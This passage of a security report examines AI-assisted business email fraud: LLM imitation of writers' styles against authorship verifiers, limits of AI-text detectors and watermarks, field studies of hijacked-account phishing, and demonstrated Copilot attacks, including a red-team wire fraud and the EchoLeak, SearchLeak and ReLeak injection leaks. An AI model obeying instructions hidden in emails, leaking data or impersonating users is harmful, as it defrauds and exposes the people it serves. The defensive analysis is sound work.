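The largest of these experiments had encouraging results for blogs but worrying ones for email. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) used six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, to imitate 400 people: 150 Enron employees, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 journalists. For each imitation, a model received five samples of the person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, and had to write that text in the person's style. A verification program then compared the result with the original. Four of the models also did the task without samples.

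| Type of text | Accepted as the same author, five samples | Accepted, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The 96% for email is less alarming given the last column, where a model that had never seen the person's writing still passed 85% of the time. That model can't have been imitating the person. It likely passed because its text covered the same points as the original, and the verifier had learned from full texts, including names and subjects. Wang and colleagues blame shared topics for a similar result in another of their tests.

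That other test is more informative. A program had to pick the five likeliest authors of each email out of 150, and it included the right person for 80% of genuine emails. It included the person being imitated for 56–62% of imitations when the model had writing samples and 27–29% when it had none. Giving a model ten samples instead of two made little difference.

Zeng and Nini got nearly the opposite result for email. They had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of many others, using Enron emails, text messages and tweets, and tested the imitations with six established verification methods. They converted each score to a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that score would be if the supposed author had written the text than if someone else had. The great majority of the ratios favored a different author, however elaborate the instructions to the model.

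The two studies' results probably differ because of the imitations' content. Zeng and Nini's imitations told somebody else's story, so their subject matter didn't make them more like the real author's writing. An office fraud would fall between the two, since an intruder with access to the clerk's mailbox can write about her real invoices. Both studies found that email is harder to judge than informal writing. The six methods were least confident about the Enron imitations and most confident about the tweets.

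Another of Zeng and Nini's results is a concern for using these methods on office email. On the Enron texts, LUAR was 69% better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than at rejecting real emails by another employee, so an intruder would have had a better chance writing his own message than using GPT-4o. Even if LUAR rejected every imitation, it rejected at most 59% of the real emails by another employee and accepted at least 41%.

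The imitations stood out because GPT-4o repeated words less than the people it was imitating. Zeng and Nini suspect that LUAR and a similar network were partly detecting machine writing instead of comparing authors. Rejecting a text because AI wrote it was correct in their experiment, where every AI-written text was an impersonation, but in the clerk's office it would be a false alarm whenever she had asked for the draft herself.

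Newer models, with the apparent exception of Gemini 3 Pro, did no better in Gupta and Ishihara's test. The researchers gave six models three reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers, about 2,100 words in all, and asked them to imitate the reviewer in a new review of another kind of product. An imitation passed if its distance from the real reviews was below the threshold of about 0.26. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT 5.2 never passed.

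Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained around 700 sentences identical to ones in the samples, while Gupta and Ishihara found 58 identical sentences when they compared the reviewers' own texts with one another. Gemini kept copying even when instructed not to. A company could look for this by comparing a suspicious email with the account's sent mail, but the clerk probably reuses whole paragraphs about delivery terms every week.

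For five of the six models, reviewers with a more consistent style were easier to imitate. Yet Stringhini and Thonnard found that profiles worked best for consistent users. If a clerk always writes the same three sentences, the company has a precise baseline, but an intruder can easily copy the pattern.

These experiments don't show how good imitation can get. Their newest models date from late 2025, and they deliberately tested what an unskilled person could do with a simple prompt. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models deceived verification systems in up to 78% of cases. Product reviews are also quite different from office email, and the people who wrote them had written far more than 60 words at a time.

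### Readers who know the writer

Someone who receives a fraudulent email decides, without a tool like LUAR, whether it sounds like her colleague. The three imitation experiments above had no human readers, so they didn't test that judgment.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes IMPersona, a rare test with people who knew the supposed author. The researchers used participants' private message histories to make models impersonate them, then had the models chat with the participants' acquaintances. Some topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, tested only style. Others, such as a song that puts you in a good mood, also required the model to know something about the person. Showing even large models examples of the person's messages did not work well. The researchers also tried further training on those messages, which takes more effort.

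A suspicious friend in a chat can ask follow-up questions, whereas someone who receives an email about an invoice may only glance at it and expects it to be dull. But she may notice that the clerk has never called her "Ms Hansen" before. Zeng and Nini's programs couldn't have used that detail because their Enron texts had no greetings or signatures.

People also judge their own AI-assisted writing differently than software does. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI drafts to sound like themselves. According to *Beating the Style Detector* (2026), which reanalysed the data, they rated the results as authentic even where a style model still found traces of AI. The comparison may have underestimated how much of their own style they added, because it used texts they had written for different tasks. Still, an email can fail an authorship check even when the clerk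 feels it is entirely their own.

### Authorship, style and intent

A company that worries about a fraudulent email may ask whether a model wrote it, whether it matches the clerk's style, or whether she intended it. Only the answer about her intent decides whether the email is a problem, and it doesn't follow from the other two:

| What happened | Did a model write it? | Does it match her style? | Did she intend it? |
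|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk types a reply | No | Yes | Yes |
| She reads and sends a Copilot draft | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| A colleague writes for her, with permission | No | Probably not | Yes |
| An intruder types a payment request | No | Probably not | No |
| An intruder has Copilot write it in her tone | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Copilot follows an instruction hidden in an email, and she sends the draft unread | Yes | Perhaps | No |

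The honest Copilot draft, the intruder's Copilot draft and the poisoned draft have identical entries for authorship and style, so even perfect measurements of either can't distinguish them. Similarly, messages typed by a helpful colleague and by an intruder both look like the writing of someone other than the clerk.

### What AI-text detectors and watermarks can establish

An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Wang and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the emails in their study. It wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the genuine Enron messages, and it flagged at least 97% of the AI-written emails when the models had seen no samples of the person's writing.

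With five samples, GPTZero flagged 83% of GPT-4o's emails but 46% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector may suit OpenAI's models better, so the difference may reflect GPTZero more than Gemini. Someone who sets up an assistant to write in her own style also makes her drafts harder to recognise as AI, even if she doesn't mean to hide anything.

Detectors also have to label mixed text as either the user's or the AI's. If a clerk keeps two sentences of an AI draft and rewrites the other three, neither label is quite right.

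A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to its output. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the software makes the model more likely to choose a word from one of them. Ordinary text takes about half its words from the favoured halves. If watermarked text takes 70%, a 100-word passage would contain 70 favoured words instead of the 50 expected by chance. That gap is four standard deviations, which is unlikely to be an accident. In a 25-word email the gap is only two standard deviations, and roughly one in forty ordinary emails would score as high by chance.

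A good watermark could show that a particular company's model wrote a longer email, but not who asked for it. An intruder who uses the clerk's Copilot gets the same watermark as the clerk. If he uses a model without a watermark, his email looks to a watermark detector like one a person typed.

### When honest email is AI-drafted too

Suppose that 40% of a company's honest email is AI-drafted, and that a detector flags 90% of AI drafts and 1% of human text. If criminals use AI for every fraudulent message, which is the best case for the detector, it flags 90% of the frauds. It also flags 36.6% of honest emails (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 1%). A fraudulent email is therefore about 2.5 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90 / 36.6).

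A flag multiplies the odds that an email is fraudulent by only 2.5. If one email in 10,000 is fraudulent, a flagged email has about a 1 in 4,100 chance of being fraudulent. The detector would also flag 3,660 of every 10,000 honest emails. If criminals used AI for only half of their messages, a flag would multiply the odds by just 1.2.

In general, if a share *a* of honest email is AI-drafted, all fraud is AI-drafted, and the detector flags a share *d* of AI drafts and *f* of human text, then

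likelihood ratio = *d* / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*).

With the same detector, the value of a flag falls quickly as honest people take up AI:

| Share of honest email that is AI-drafted | How many times likelier a flag is for fraud |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90 |
| 5% | 17 |
| 20% | 4.8 |
| 40% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 |

A better detector would barely help. A perfect one would have a ratio of 1/*a*, or 2.5 when *a* is 40%. GPTZero's ratio on Gemini's email imitations was already 2.4, even though it missed more than half of them. The limit comes from how many honest people use AI, which a vendor can't change.

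Individual employees can differ from the company average. If one buyer never uses AI, a flag on an email from his account is much stronger evidence than a flag on the clerk's, possibly close to the 90 in the table's first row. But it could also mean that he has just tried Copilot for the first time. The company can check Copilot's records, and a flagged email would deserve a closer look if the account had no recent Copilot activity.

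### Linking a message to the request behind it

A company that runs its own assistant could record which session and request produced each email draft, rather than guess from the wording whether the assistant wrote it. Microsoft documents no such record for Copilot, so what follows is only a possible design.

When the clerk asks for a reply, the assistant would give the draft an identifier and store that identifier with her request, the account, the time and the items the assistant had read. If she keeps the draft, the mail program would store the identifier in a hidden property of the message. When she presses Send, the mail server would record the identifier with the message's own ID and remove the hidden property so that the recipient doesn't receive it. The server could also sign this record cryptographically, which would reveal any later change.

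An investigator could then work backwards from a suspicious email. Suppose a message from the clerk's account gives a supplier's new bank details. The link leads to a request made at 15:04, "reply to this supplier", and to a draft that already contained the new account number. The number isn't in the request or the company's supplier records, but it is in an email that the assistant had read. That email is probably the source, and it may have contained a hidden instruction. If the draft had contained the old number, somebody must have changed it afterwards, and the assistant would not have caused the change.

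This comparison is far more specific than a style score. It also works on a 25-word email, and it doesn't weaken as more colleagues use AI. The company could run it automatically on the few messages that contain payment details, and stop any whose account number came from neither the user nor the supplier records.

The link would still show only that a particular session produced a particular draft. If an intruder signed in as the clerk, the system would accurately record the request under her name. The record also wouldn't show whether the clerk had read the draft before sending it.

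A missing link would prove even less, because she may have typed the email herself, pasted it from ChatGPT, or copied it by hand from another screen. The system may also have failed to record the link, as Copilot's logs have sometimes missed other things. A company that treated every unlinked email as human-written would give intruders a reason to use an outside tool.

To save space and protect privacy, the company could keep only a cryptographic fingerprint of each draft, a short code calculated from its text. But changing even one comma changes the fingerprint, so the company could confirm only the drafts the clerk sent unedited. To see what she edited, the company needs the text itself, which its retention policy may delete before anyone discovers the fraud.

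Somebody has to ask the clerk to find out what she intended, through a channel the intruder doesn't control. IdentityMailer's phone code was a partial check of this kind, because it would have stopped an intruder who didn't have her phone. But it wouldn't have stopped a poisoned draft that she sent without reading, because she would have entered the code herself.

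## Field studies of email security when the sender's account is genuine

Email filters can detect an attack without recognising the writer's style, because they also check which server sent a message, where its links lead and who receives it. If an intruder writes from an employee's real mailbox, the server check is useless, but the link and recipient checks can still catch the attack. In a large field study from 2018, such checks caught most known attacks of this kind and raised about one false alarm per company per month. But nearly all of those attackers wrote to more than a hundred people, usually with a link, whereas a fraudulent payment request may go to one person and contain no link.

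### What a filter checks

Suppose the clerk's company receives an email that appears to come from her supplier. Its mail server can use three authentication protocols, which Luo, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, describe:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) compares the server that sent the message with a list of permitted servers that the supplier's domain publishes.
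- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) relies on a cryptographic signature. The supplier's server signs the message with a private key, and the recipient's server verifies the signature with a public key from the supplier's domain.
- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) lets the supplier's domain state what recipients should do with messages that fail the other two, such as rejecting them.

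A pass means that the message came through a server authorized for the domain. It doesn't identify who wrote it, so messages an intruder sends from the supplier's real mailbox also pass.

Authentication was a weak signal even for ordinary phishing from outside. Luo and colleagues had data on 4 billion clean emails and over 800,000 phishing emails that reached employees at thousands of organisations in three months of 2020 and 2021. In January 2020, 30% of the clean emails passed DMARC, compared with 10% of the phishing. A company that rejected everything without a pass would have lost most of its legitimate mail. (Pass rates may well have risen since then.)

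Filters also consider the reputation of the sending server. About half of the phishing came from 200 internet addresses, which sent less than 1% of the legitimate email. But three networks belonging to Amazon and Microsoft sent 31% of the phishing, and no company can block them because they also sent 60% of the legitimate email. Of the 132 networks that sent a high proportion of phishing in at least one of the three months, only nine did so in all three. Server reputation doesn't expose a hijacked account, because the account sends from its employer's usual servers.

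The remaining checks look at the message itself and at the people involved:

| Check | Email from a forged or unfamiliar address | Email from the clerk's real mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | May expose the forgery | Passes as usual |
| Server reputation | Helps if the server has sent phishing before | Reflects the company's own good record |
| Links and attachments | Works | Works, if the email has any |
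| Wording | Catches familiar tricks | Catches familiar tricks |
| Sender-recipient history | A new sender stands out | Works only if the intruder writes to unusual people |

A filter that inspects only mail arriving from outside the company won't check a message from one employee to another, because that message never leaves the company's mail system.

### The 2018 study of hijacked accounts

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examined phishing emails that intruders sent from hijacked work accounts to colleagues and outside contacts. The researchers worked with the email security company Barracuda Networks and collected 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations between April and October 2018. They chose 23 of the organisations because they had reported such attacks, and the other 69 at random. Ten of those 69, or 14%, had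 at least one attack during the seven months.

Their detector used five features of each email:

| Feature | Weight in the detector |
|---|---|
| Popularity of the least popular website it linked to | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | 0.34 |
| Similarity of the recipients to any group an employee had written to in the past month | 0.17 |
| Presence of any of about 150 phrases common in phishing | 0.06 |
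| How often employees had recently sent links to the same site | 0.01 |

A classifier learned to combine these from reported attacks and a sample of ordinary emails, with 200 ordinary emails for each attack. The researchers trained it on emails from April to June at 52 organisations, then tested it on emails from July to October at all 92, retraining it each month. This is stricter than the random split that Zavrak criticised in tests on agent traces, because the detector never learned from emails later than the ones it was tested on, and it was also tested on 40 new organisations.

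In the test months the detector caught 96 of 110 known incidents, a recall of 87%, counting all emails with the same sender and subject line as one incident. It also raised 316 false alarms (312 according to another passage in the paper) on 87 million emails, so only 23% of its alerts were correct. Still, the average organisation received little more than one alert a month, true or false, which even a small security team can investigate. Stringhini and Thonnard's IdentityMailer, at its best false-positive rate of 1.7%, would have raised about 1.5 million false alarms on the same number of emails.

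The recall figure is probably too high because 49 of the 110 incidents were found only by the detector, so they count as successes by definition. Of the 61 incidents that users reported, the detector caught 47, or 77%. Even those reports favour attacks that employees can recognise, so the number of careful attacks the detector missed is unknown.

The researchers confirmed incidents by hand. They read the message, checked its link and recipients, and in difficult cases read the replies for signs of alarm or a later note from the account's owner denying sending it. They also had to establish that the account was real. They counted a copy in the owner's Sent Items folder as evidence of a hijacked account, along with a pass from SPF or DKIM, although mail filters normally treat a pass as a sign that a message is legitimate. They then ruled out security training exercises, partly by checking that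 nearly all the accounts had sent ordinary emails in the month before.

In 147 of 180 incidents, the attackers sent phishing emails during the account's usual hours, spread over the day much like the owner's own email. Another 18 incidents fell outside those hours, and 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing for a month. This undermines the old assumption, found in Denning's example of a stolen password, that an intruder signs in at a different hour from the real user. A detector that relied on the time of day would have missed more than four-fifths of the attacks.

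### A payment request with no link

Suppose an intruder writes from the clerk's mailbox to the payments desk: "Hansen has changed banks. Please use the account below from now on." The email has one recipient, whom the clerk emails every week. It has no link for the detector to look up, and it needn't contain any phrases that urge people to click. The email looks like ordinary mail on all five features.

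Ho and colleagues say they designed the detector for links. It missed 22 incidents over the whole study, 12 of which used attachments instead. More training examples would not help it catch the payment request, because of the overlap limit described earlier. The detector would need a different kind of information, such as whether the account number matches the supplier's record.

Only 40 of this study's 1,902 phishing emails contained a fake wire transfer or a malicious attachment. The detector couldn't find such emails, so all 40 came from user reports. Employees are likely to obey a convincing request for payment instead of reporting it, so the low count doesn't show that payment fraud from hijacked accounts is rare.

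### What later studies add

*A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined what intruders do before they send anything. The study used Office 365 audit logs from August 2019 to January 2020 for 159 hijacked accounts at 111 organisations. Barracuda's detectors had flagged each account, and the organisation's staff had confirmed the takeover.

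The researchers attributed a sign-in to the intruder if it came from a country new to the account, or from a new state or province on a new type of device. In a manual check of 20 accounts, these rules wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless sign-ins. They also missed intruders who signed in from near the real user, which had happened in at least six of ten accounts where the rules found nothing.

Intruders were active for at least a day in 51% of the accounts and for at least a week in 37%. In about a third, the activity before and after a long pause came from different places and internet providers, which suggests that one group had sold the account to another. Only 11 of the 159 accounts sent an email that Barracuda's detectors flagged as malicious, and in seven of those, the first phishing email came three days after the intruder first signed in. A company watching outgoing mail therefore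 had nothing obvious to catch in most of these accounts, and in the rest the intruder had often been reading mail for days before there was anything to catch.

An assistant's log could help most during that waiting period, because an intruder who asks Copilot about invoices leaves a record before he sends anything. But the assistant may also shorten the wait by finding the right invoice in a minute.

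The study also found that intruders opened only email applications in 78% of the accounts and opened SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, in 17%. These figures may no longer be a good guide, because an intruder who once had to browse through unfamiliar folders can now ask the assistant in Outlook a question and have it search the files.

The attackers in Ho and colleagues' study had no modern language models, and few tailored their messages. Only 13 of the 180 incidents used a topic specific to the recipient or organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. Tailoring takes much less effort with AI. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants in which researchers searched the web for information about each person and had a model write the email. Participants clicked almost three times as often as on generic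 phishing, whether a human or a model had written the generic version. The advantage came from the personal details, and an intruder reading someone's mailbox would have far better details than a web search provides.

Two other papers summarise earlier research closer to the case of a hijacked account. According to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a 2024 study found that lateral phishing written by a language model worked as well as messages by communications professionals, particularly when it used internal information. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an 11-month study, possibly the same one, that targeted about 9,000 staff. People who had fallen for earlier campaigns were two to three times as susceptible, even after training. The 11-month study's researchers also built a detector that identified 98.96% of the AI-written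 phishing, but that figure doesn't measure how many legitimate AI-drafted emails the detector would flag.

These experiments measure what AI could do for an attacker. To estimate how often attackers use it, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, ran three AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by Barracuda. They calibrated the detectors on emails from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, at least 14% of the business email compromise messages and at least 51% of the spam were AI-written. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), attackers seemed to use AI to polish their language and test different wordings. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda detected, so the true share is higher if AI helps emails escape detection.

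Barracuda took part in all four of these field studies and sells products based on such research. The data also come from its own customers, mostly in the United States and Europe. Still, academic researchers worked on each study, and they published limitations that marketing material would probably omit. The studies' age is a more serious problem, because no later study seems to have repeated Ho and colleagues' test on hijacked accounts now that both employees and intruders have AI assistants.

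### What the fraud figures leave out

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. CyberScoop noted that most of the money went by wire transfer.

The FBI links AI to only 135 of those complaints, or 0.5%, with losses of $30 million. The true share may be higher, because a complaint gets this label when it contains information about AI, and someone who receives a well-written email about an invoice usually can't tell how the sender wrote it. The FBI suggests, in its discussion of investment fraud, that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Hao and colleagues' 14% isn't directly comparable, because it comes from the text of emails, including attempts that may never have cost anyone money.

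The figures can't show a trend yet, because the FBI didn't record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024. Its totals also combine fraud sent from hijacked mailboxes with fraud that imitates an address, and "AI-related" could cover a cloned voice on the telephone as well as an email. A case in which an intruder used the victim's own assistant would at best be one of the 135, with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

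### What each layer misses

Suppose the intruder in the clerk's account uses her assistant to prepare the fraud but sends the email himself. The evidence ends up in two places:

| Step | Email layer | Assistant's log |
|---|---|---|
| He asks for large open invoices | No record | Time of the request and items opened |
| He has the supplier's emails summarised | No record | Items opened |
| He requests three drafts and discards two | No record of the discarded drafts | Text of the responses, if the company has kept it |
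| He sets up a mailbox rule to hide replies | The mail system can record the new rule | No record |
| He sends the third draft | Recipient, wording and delivery | No identifier for the sent email |
| The payments desk replies with a question | The reply, and possibly its deletion | No record, unless the assistant reads it |

Neither column is enough on its own. The email layer records the fraudulent message but not the search that led to it, so an analyst may mistake the message for the clerk's routine business. The assistant's log shows a search for invoices, which could also be routine, but not what followed.

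Ho and colleagues had no record of what intruders had searched for, so they inferred it from who received the phishing emails. They concluded that intruders had probably chosen recipients from the owner's existing contacts in 44 of the 154 hijacked accounts, because each of the 44 had written to at least a third of the people the owner had recently emailed. They suggested that future detectors could look for unusual searches inside the account. A search made through an assistant would leave that kind of evidence.

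In 107 of the hijacked accounts, at least one recipient replied to the phishing email, and in 27 the intruder wrote back to reassure someone. One of these answers told the recipient that the document was safe to open. If the intruder types such an answer himself instead of using the assistant, only the mail system has a record of it, so a company that monitored only the assistant would not see that a colleague had become suspicious.

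### Emails that are harmless to people

An email carrying instructions for an assistant can pass a good filter that is working correctly. Most filters look for ways to harm a reader, such as a link to a false sign-in page, a dangerous attachment or pressure to pay. An injected instruction may work without any of these. For example, a line telling the assistant to leave a late-delivery warning out of its summary gives the clerk nothing to click, and she may not notice the line.

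An injected instruction sent from a supplier's hijacked account passes authentication and comes from a company the recipient's employer has corresponded with for years. The 150 phrases in Ho and colleagues' detector wouldn't help, since they come from link text meant to tempt a person. The detectors that labelled Luo and colleagues' emails looked for phishing with links, so they would have labelled such a message clean. Field studies like these therefore can't show how often injected instructions reach employees.

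The filter also can't compare the instruction with the clerk's request, because it inspects the message before the clerk makes one. It could hold back every message that appears to address an assistant, but that would also stop legitimate ones, such as a colleague's advice on how to phrase a request to Copilot.

### Checks that work whoever wrote the text

AI-written text weakens the email layer less than one might expect. In Ho and colleagues' detector, suspicious phrases had a weight of only 0.06, while the popularity of linked sites had 0.42. If the clerk's account sends a link to a site that almost nobody visits, the popularity check works equally well whether she, an intruder or Copilot wrote the email.

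A filter can also check who receives an email. A purchasing clerk who suddenly writes to 300 colleagues is unusual, however natural the email sounds. AI could weaken this check by making it easy to write a separate message to each person, so a filter should count how many people an account contacts in an hour as well as the number of recipients on each email. The check does little to catch an intruder who writes only to the payments desk.

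Mailbox rules, which are standing instructions to the mail system, can expose that quieter intruder. People use them for harmless tasks such as filing newsletters, but a rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address, or deletes every message containing "Hansen", is much more suspicious, especially just after a sign-in from a new device. When Shah and colleagues checked their method, their supporting evidence included forwarding rules that Barracuda had flagged, but they didn't report how many intruders such alerts catch. Some intruders also don't use rules. In Ho and colleagues' study, 30 of the 154 deleted their phishing emails or the replies within 30 seconds of sending or receiving them, apparently by hand.

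For payment fraud, the most useful check is for software to compare the account number in a message with the one in the company's supplier records. This check doesn't depend on whether the clerk, an intruder or an assistant wrote the email, or on whether it contains a link. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a mismatch isn't proof of fraud, but mismatches should be rare enough for someone to call the supplier each time. The caller should use a phone number already on file, because the one in the email may belong to the intruder.

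## Demonstrated attacks and reported failures in office assistants

Researchers have used Copilot to turn one hijacked mailbox into a payment fraud, and have used a single email or link to make it leak company data. These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not how often criminals carry them out. Microsoft and the researchers know of no victims of the data leaks, but outsiders can hardly check this because Microsoft holds most of the relevant records.

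### From one mailbox to a $247,500 payment

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect and co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, presented five ways to misuse Copilot. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, explains that several of them started from an email account the intruder already controlled. Copilot could then find sensitive documents for the intruder and write to the account owner's colleagues in the owner's style. Bargury also used prompts that made Copilot reveal information the user had no permission to see, despite the limit Microsoft describes. Lazzaro calls these proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals widely used Copilot this way.

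Two years later, in a controlled test in August 2026, Barracuda's red team, whose job is to play the attacker, carried out one such fraud from start to finish. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* describes the test, which began with one employee's hijacked account. The team first had Copilot create a mailbox rule that moved sign-in notifications to Deleted Items, so that the employee wouldn't notice an unfamiliar sign-in. They then asked Copilot about the company's executives and the employee's current conversations, including a thread with the chief executive. Copilot wrote the chief executive a message in the employee's style and left a gap for a link.

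The chief executive clicked the link, thinking it was an invoice. The link led through a server that captured the session token, data that Microsoft 365 uses to recognize a user who has already signed in. With the token, the team could enter the account despite multifactor authentication.

There the attackers created the same rule, then told Copilot that they had been busy and wanted a reminder of recent invoices, amounts and upcoming transfers. Within seconds it listed a $247,500 wire transfer awaiting final approval. Copilot drafted a request to the finance team, in the chief executive's tone, to change the recipient's bank details. Another rule redirected the finance team's messages to an outside address, where the attackers could answer any questions. The finance team changed the details and sent the money. The attackers then used Copilot to find the messages related to the fraud and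 removed them.

The first column of this table follows Barracuda's account. Barracuda published no logs, so the other columns are inferences from what the three layers can generally record.

| Reported stage | Identity layer | Application layer | Email layer | Would it look unusual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers enter the employee's account | Sign-in, device and place | Nothing | A sign-in notification | Yes, if the device or place is new |
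| Copilot creates a rule to hide sign-in notifications | Nothing new | A Copilot request | The new rule | Yes, because few people hide security notices |
| They ask about executives and current conversations | Nothing new | Items opened, and the wording in the mailbox copy | Nothing | Slightly, though a new employee might ask the same |
| Copilot drafts a message to the chief executive | Nothing new | Items opened, and the draft | Nothing until they send it | No |
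| The chief executive clicks, and they take over the session | A session from a new device or place | Nothing | An internal message with a link to an unfamiliar site | Yes, in both layers |
| They hide notifications in the second account | Nothing new | A Copilot request | The same rule again | Yes, more than the first time |
| They ask for invoices and upcoming transfers | Nothing new | Financial emails opened | Nothing | Hardly, since chief executives ask such things |
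| They ask the finance team to change bank details | Nothing new | Items opened, and the draft | A genuine sender and a usual recipient | Only if software compares account numbers |
| A rule redirects the finance team's messages | Nothing new | Possibly a Copilot request | The rule and the redirected messages | Yes, strongly |
| They find and remove the evidence | Nothing new | A request, and the items found | Deletions | Perhaps, if there are many |

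The attackers used Copilot for much of the attack, but most of their requests to it look harmless. The clearest signs of the attack are the mailbox rules, the new session and the link, all of which security teams were looking for long before office assistants existed. According to IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, Daniel Avulov, a researcher on the red team, said that attack patterns remain the same and that defenders should use the telemetry they already have and detect attacks quickly. The first suspicious rule appeared before the attackers had approached the chief executive, so a security team that investigated it promptly could have prevented the rest of the attack.

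Copilot's log would be more useful after the fraud. Barracuda says that by asking Copilot, the attackers avoided the suspicious searches and bulk downloads that might have exposed them. But the log should list the items Copilot opened, so investigators would know what the attackers had learned and which other payments might be at risk. Copilot's search for incriminating emails during the clean-up should also leave a list of them in the audit record, which remains after the emails are deleted.

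Barracuda sells email security and account monitoring, so it gains from presenting the attack as dangerous but preventable. It says that the final request to the finance team contained nothing traditional email security would flag, but that its own products would catch the attack. These claims could both be true, because the products check for the malicious link and the mailbox rules at other stages. But Barracuda doesn't report testing the attack with its products switched on. The link also went from one employee to another, so a filter for outside mail would have missed it.

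The test also can't support Barracuda's main claim, that an assistant greatly increases the speed, scale and effectiveness of such attacks, because Barracuda reports no comparison with the same attack done by hand. The only timing it gives is the few seconds Copilot took to list the financial emails.

The payment is also weak evidence of how a real finance team would behave. The setting seems invented. The transfer names Lackawanna County, where the American sitcom *The Office* takes place, and the attackers' outside address includes the name of a fictional start-up from the series. Barracuda doesn't say whether whoever approved the payment knew about the test. But the attackers' last mailbox rule is realistic, and it shows why confirmation by email is not enough. The finance team's reply about the new bank details went straight to the attackers, while a phone call to the chief executive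 would have exposed the fraud.

### Emails and links that made Copilot leak data

Bargury also demonstrated a payment fraud that needed no hijacked account. The attacker emails an employee and presents his own bank details as those of a trusted company. If the employee later asks Copilot for that company's bank details, Copilot may find the email and repeat the attacker's account number. The email needs no hidden instruction, so an injection detector might find nothing. Comparing the number with the employer's supplier records would still catch the error.

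In 2025 and 2026, researchers found more serious flaws, which let an outsider extract data from Copilot. Microsoft fixed each of them, so there is little doubt that they were real, even though the companies that found them sell protection against such attacks.

The first of these attacks was EchoLeak. Aim Security, an AI security company, found that an ordinary-looking email could make Copilot disclose anything in its working context. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) lists the data at risk: the chat history, anything Copilot had fetched from the user's mail, files and Teams chats, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

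"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, though the attack can still depend on something else the victim does. Fortune (2025) reported that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email when the user asked it a question. An employee who never used Copilot would therefore have been safe from this attack, while frequent use would have given the attacker many chances.

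When Copilot answered, the user's app automatically contacted a Microsoft Teams service, which passed the data to the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that the attacker's server would log a request from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's internet address. In their timeline, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June.

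The **SearchLeak** attack required one click on a link to Microsoft's own website. Varonis, a data security company, found that the link could contain instructions that Copilot's search page carried out as soon as it opened. The link resembles the one in Microsoft's hypothetical example of the finance analyst, but it made Copilot steal data instead of slanting a summary. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that the attack could reach emails, calendar entries and any indexed file the user could open. One-time security codes were among the most urgent targets because they often expire within a few minutes.

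The user's browser sent the stolen data to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Varonis described it on 15 June 2026. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, compared with 9.3 for EchoLeak. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the 6.5 to the fact that the attack needed the user to click a link.

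**ReLeak** is a set of three flaws found by much the same team as EchoLeak, which now works for the network security company Cato Networks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced them on 3 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. An attacker's email could again make Copilot retrieve data, such as documents and financial information, and send it out while handling a normal request. Each flaw provided a separate way out for the data:

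- The first again ran through Bing, which received the data from the user's browser and contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed it on 15 November.
- In the second, Copilot put a link containing the data into a document. Microsoft's background processes then followed the link. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
- In the third, Copilot ran code on Microsoft's servers that contacted the attacker's server directly. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

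According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, the researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took 28 to 50 days to fix the third flaw and 87 to 109 days to fix the first.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot | Click a link | Use Copilot |
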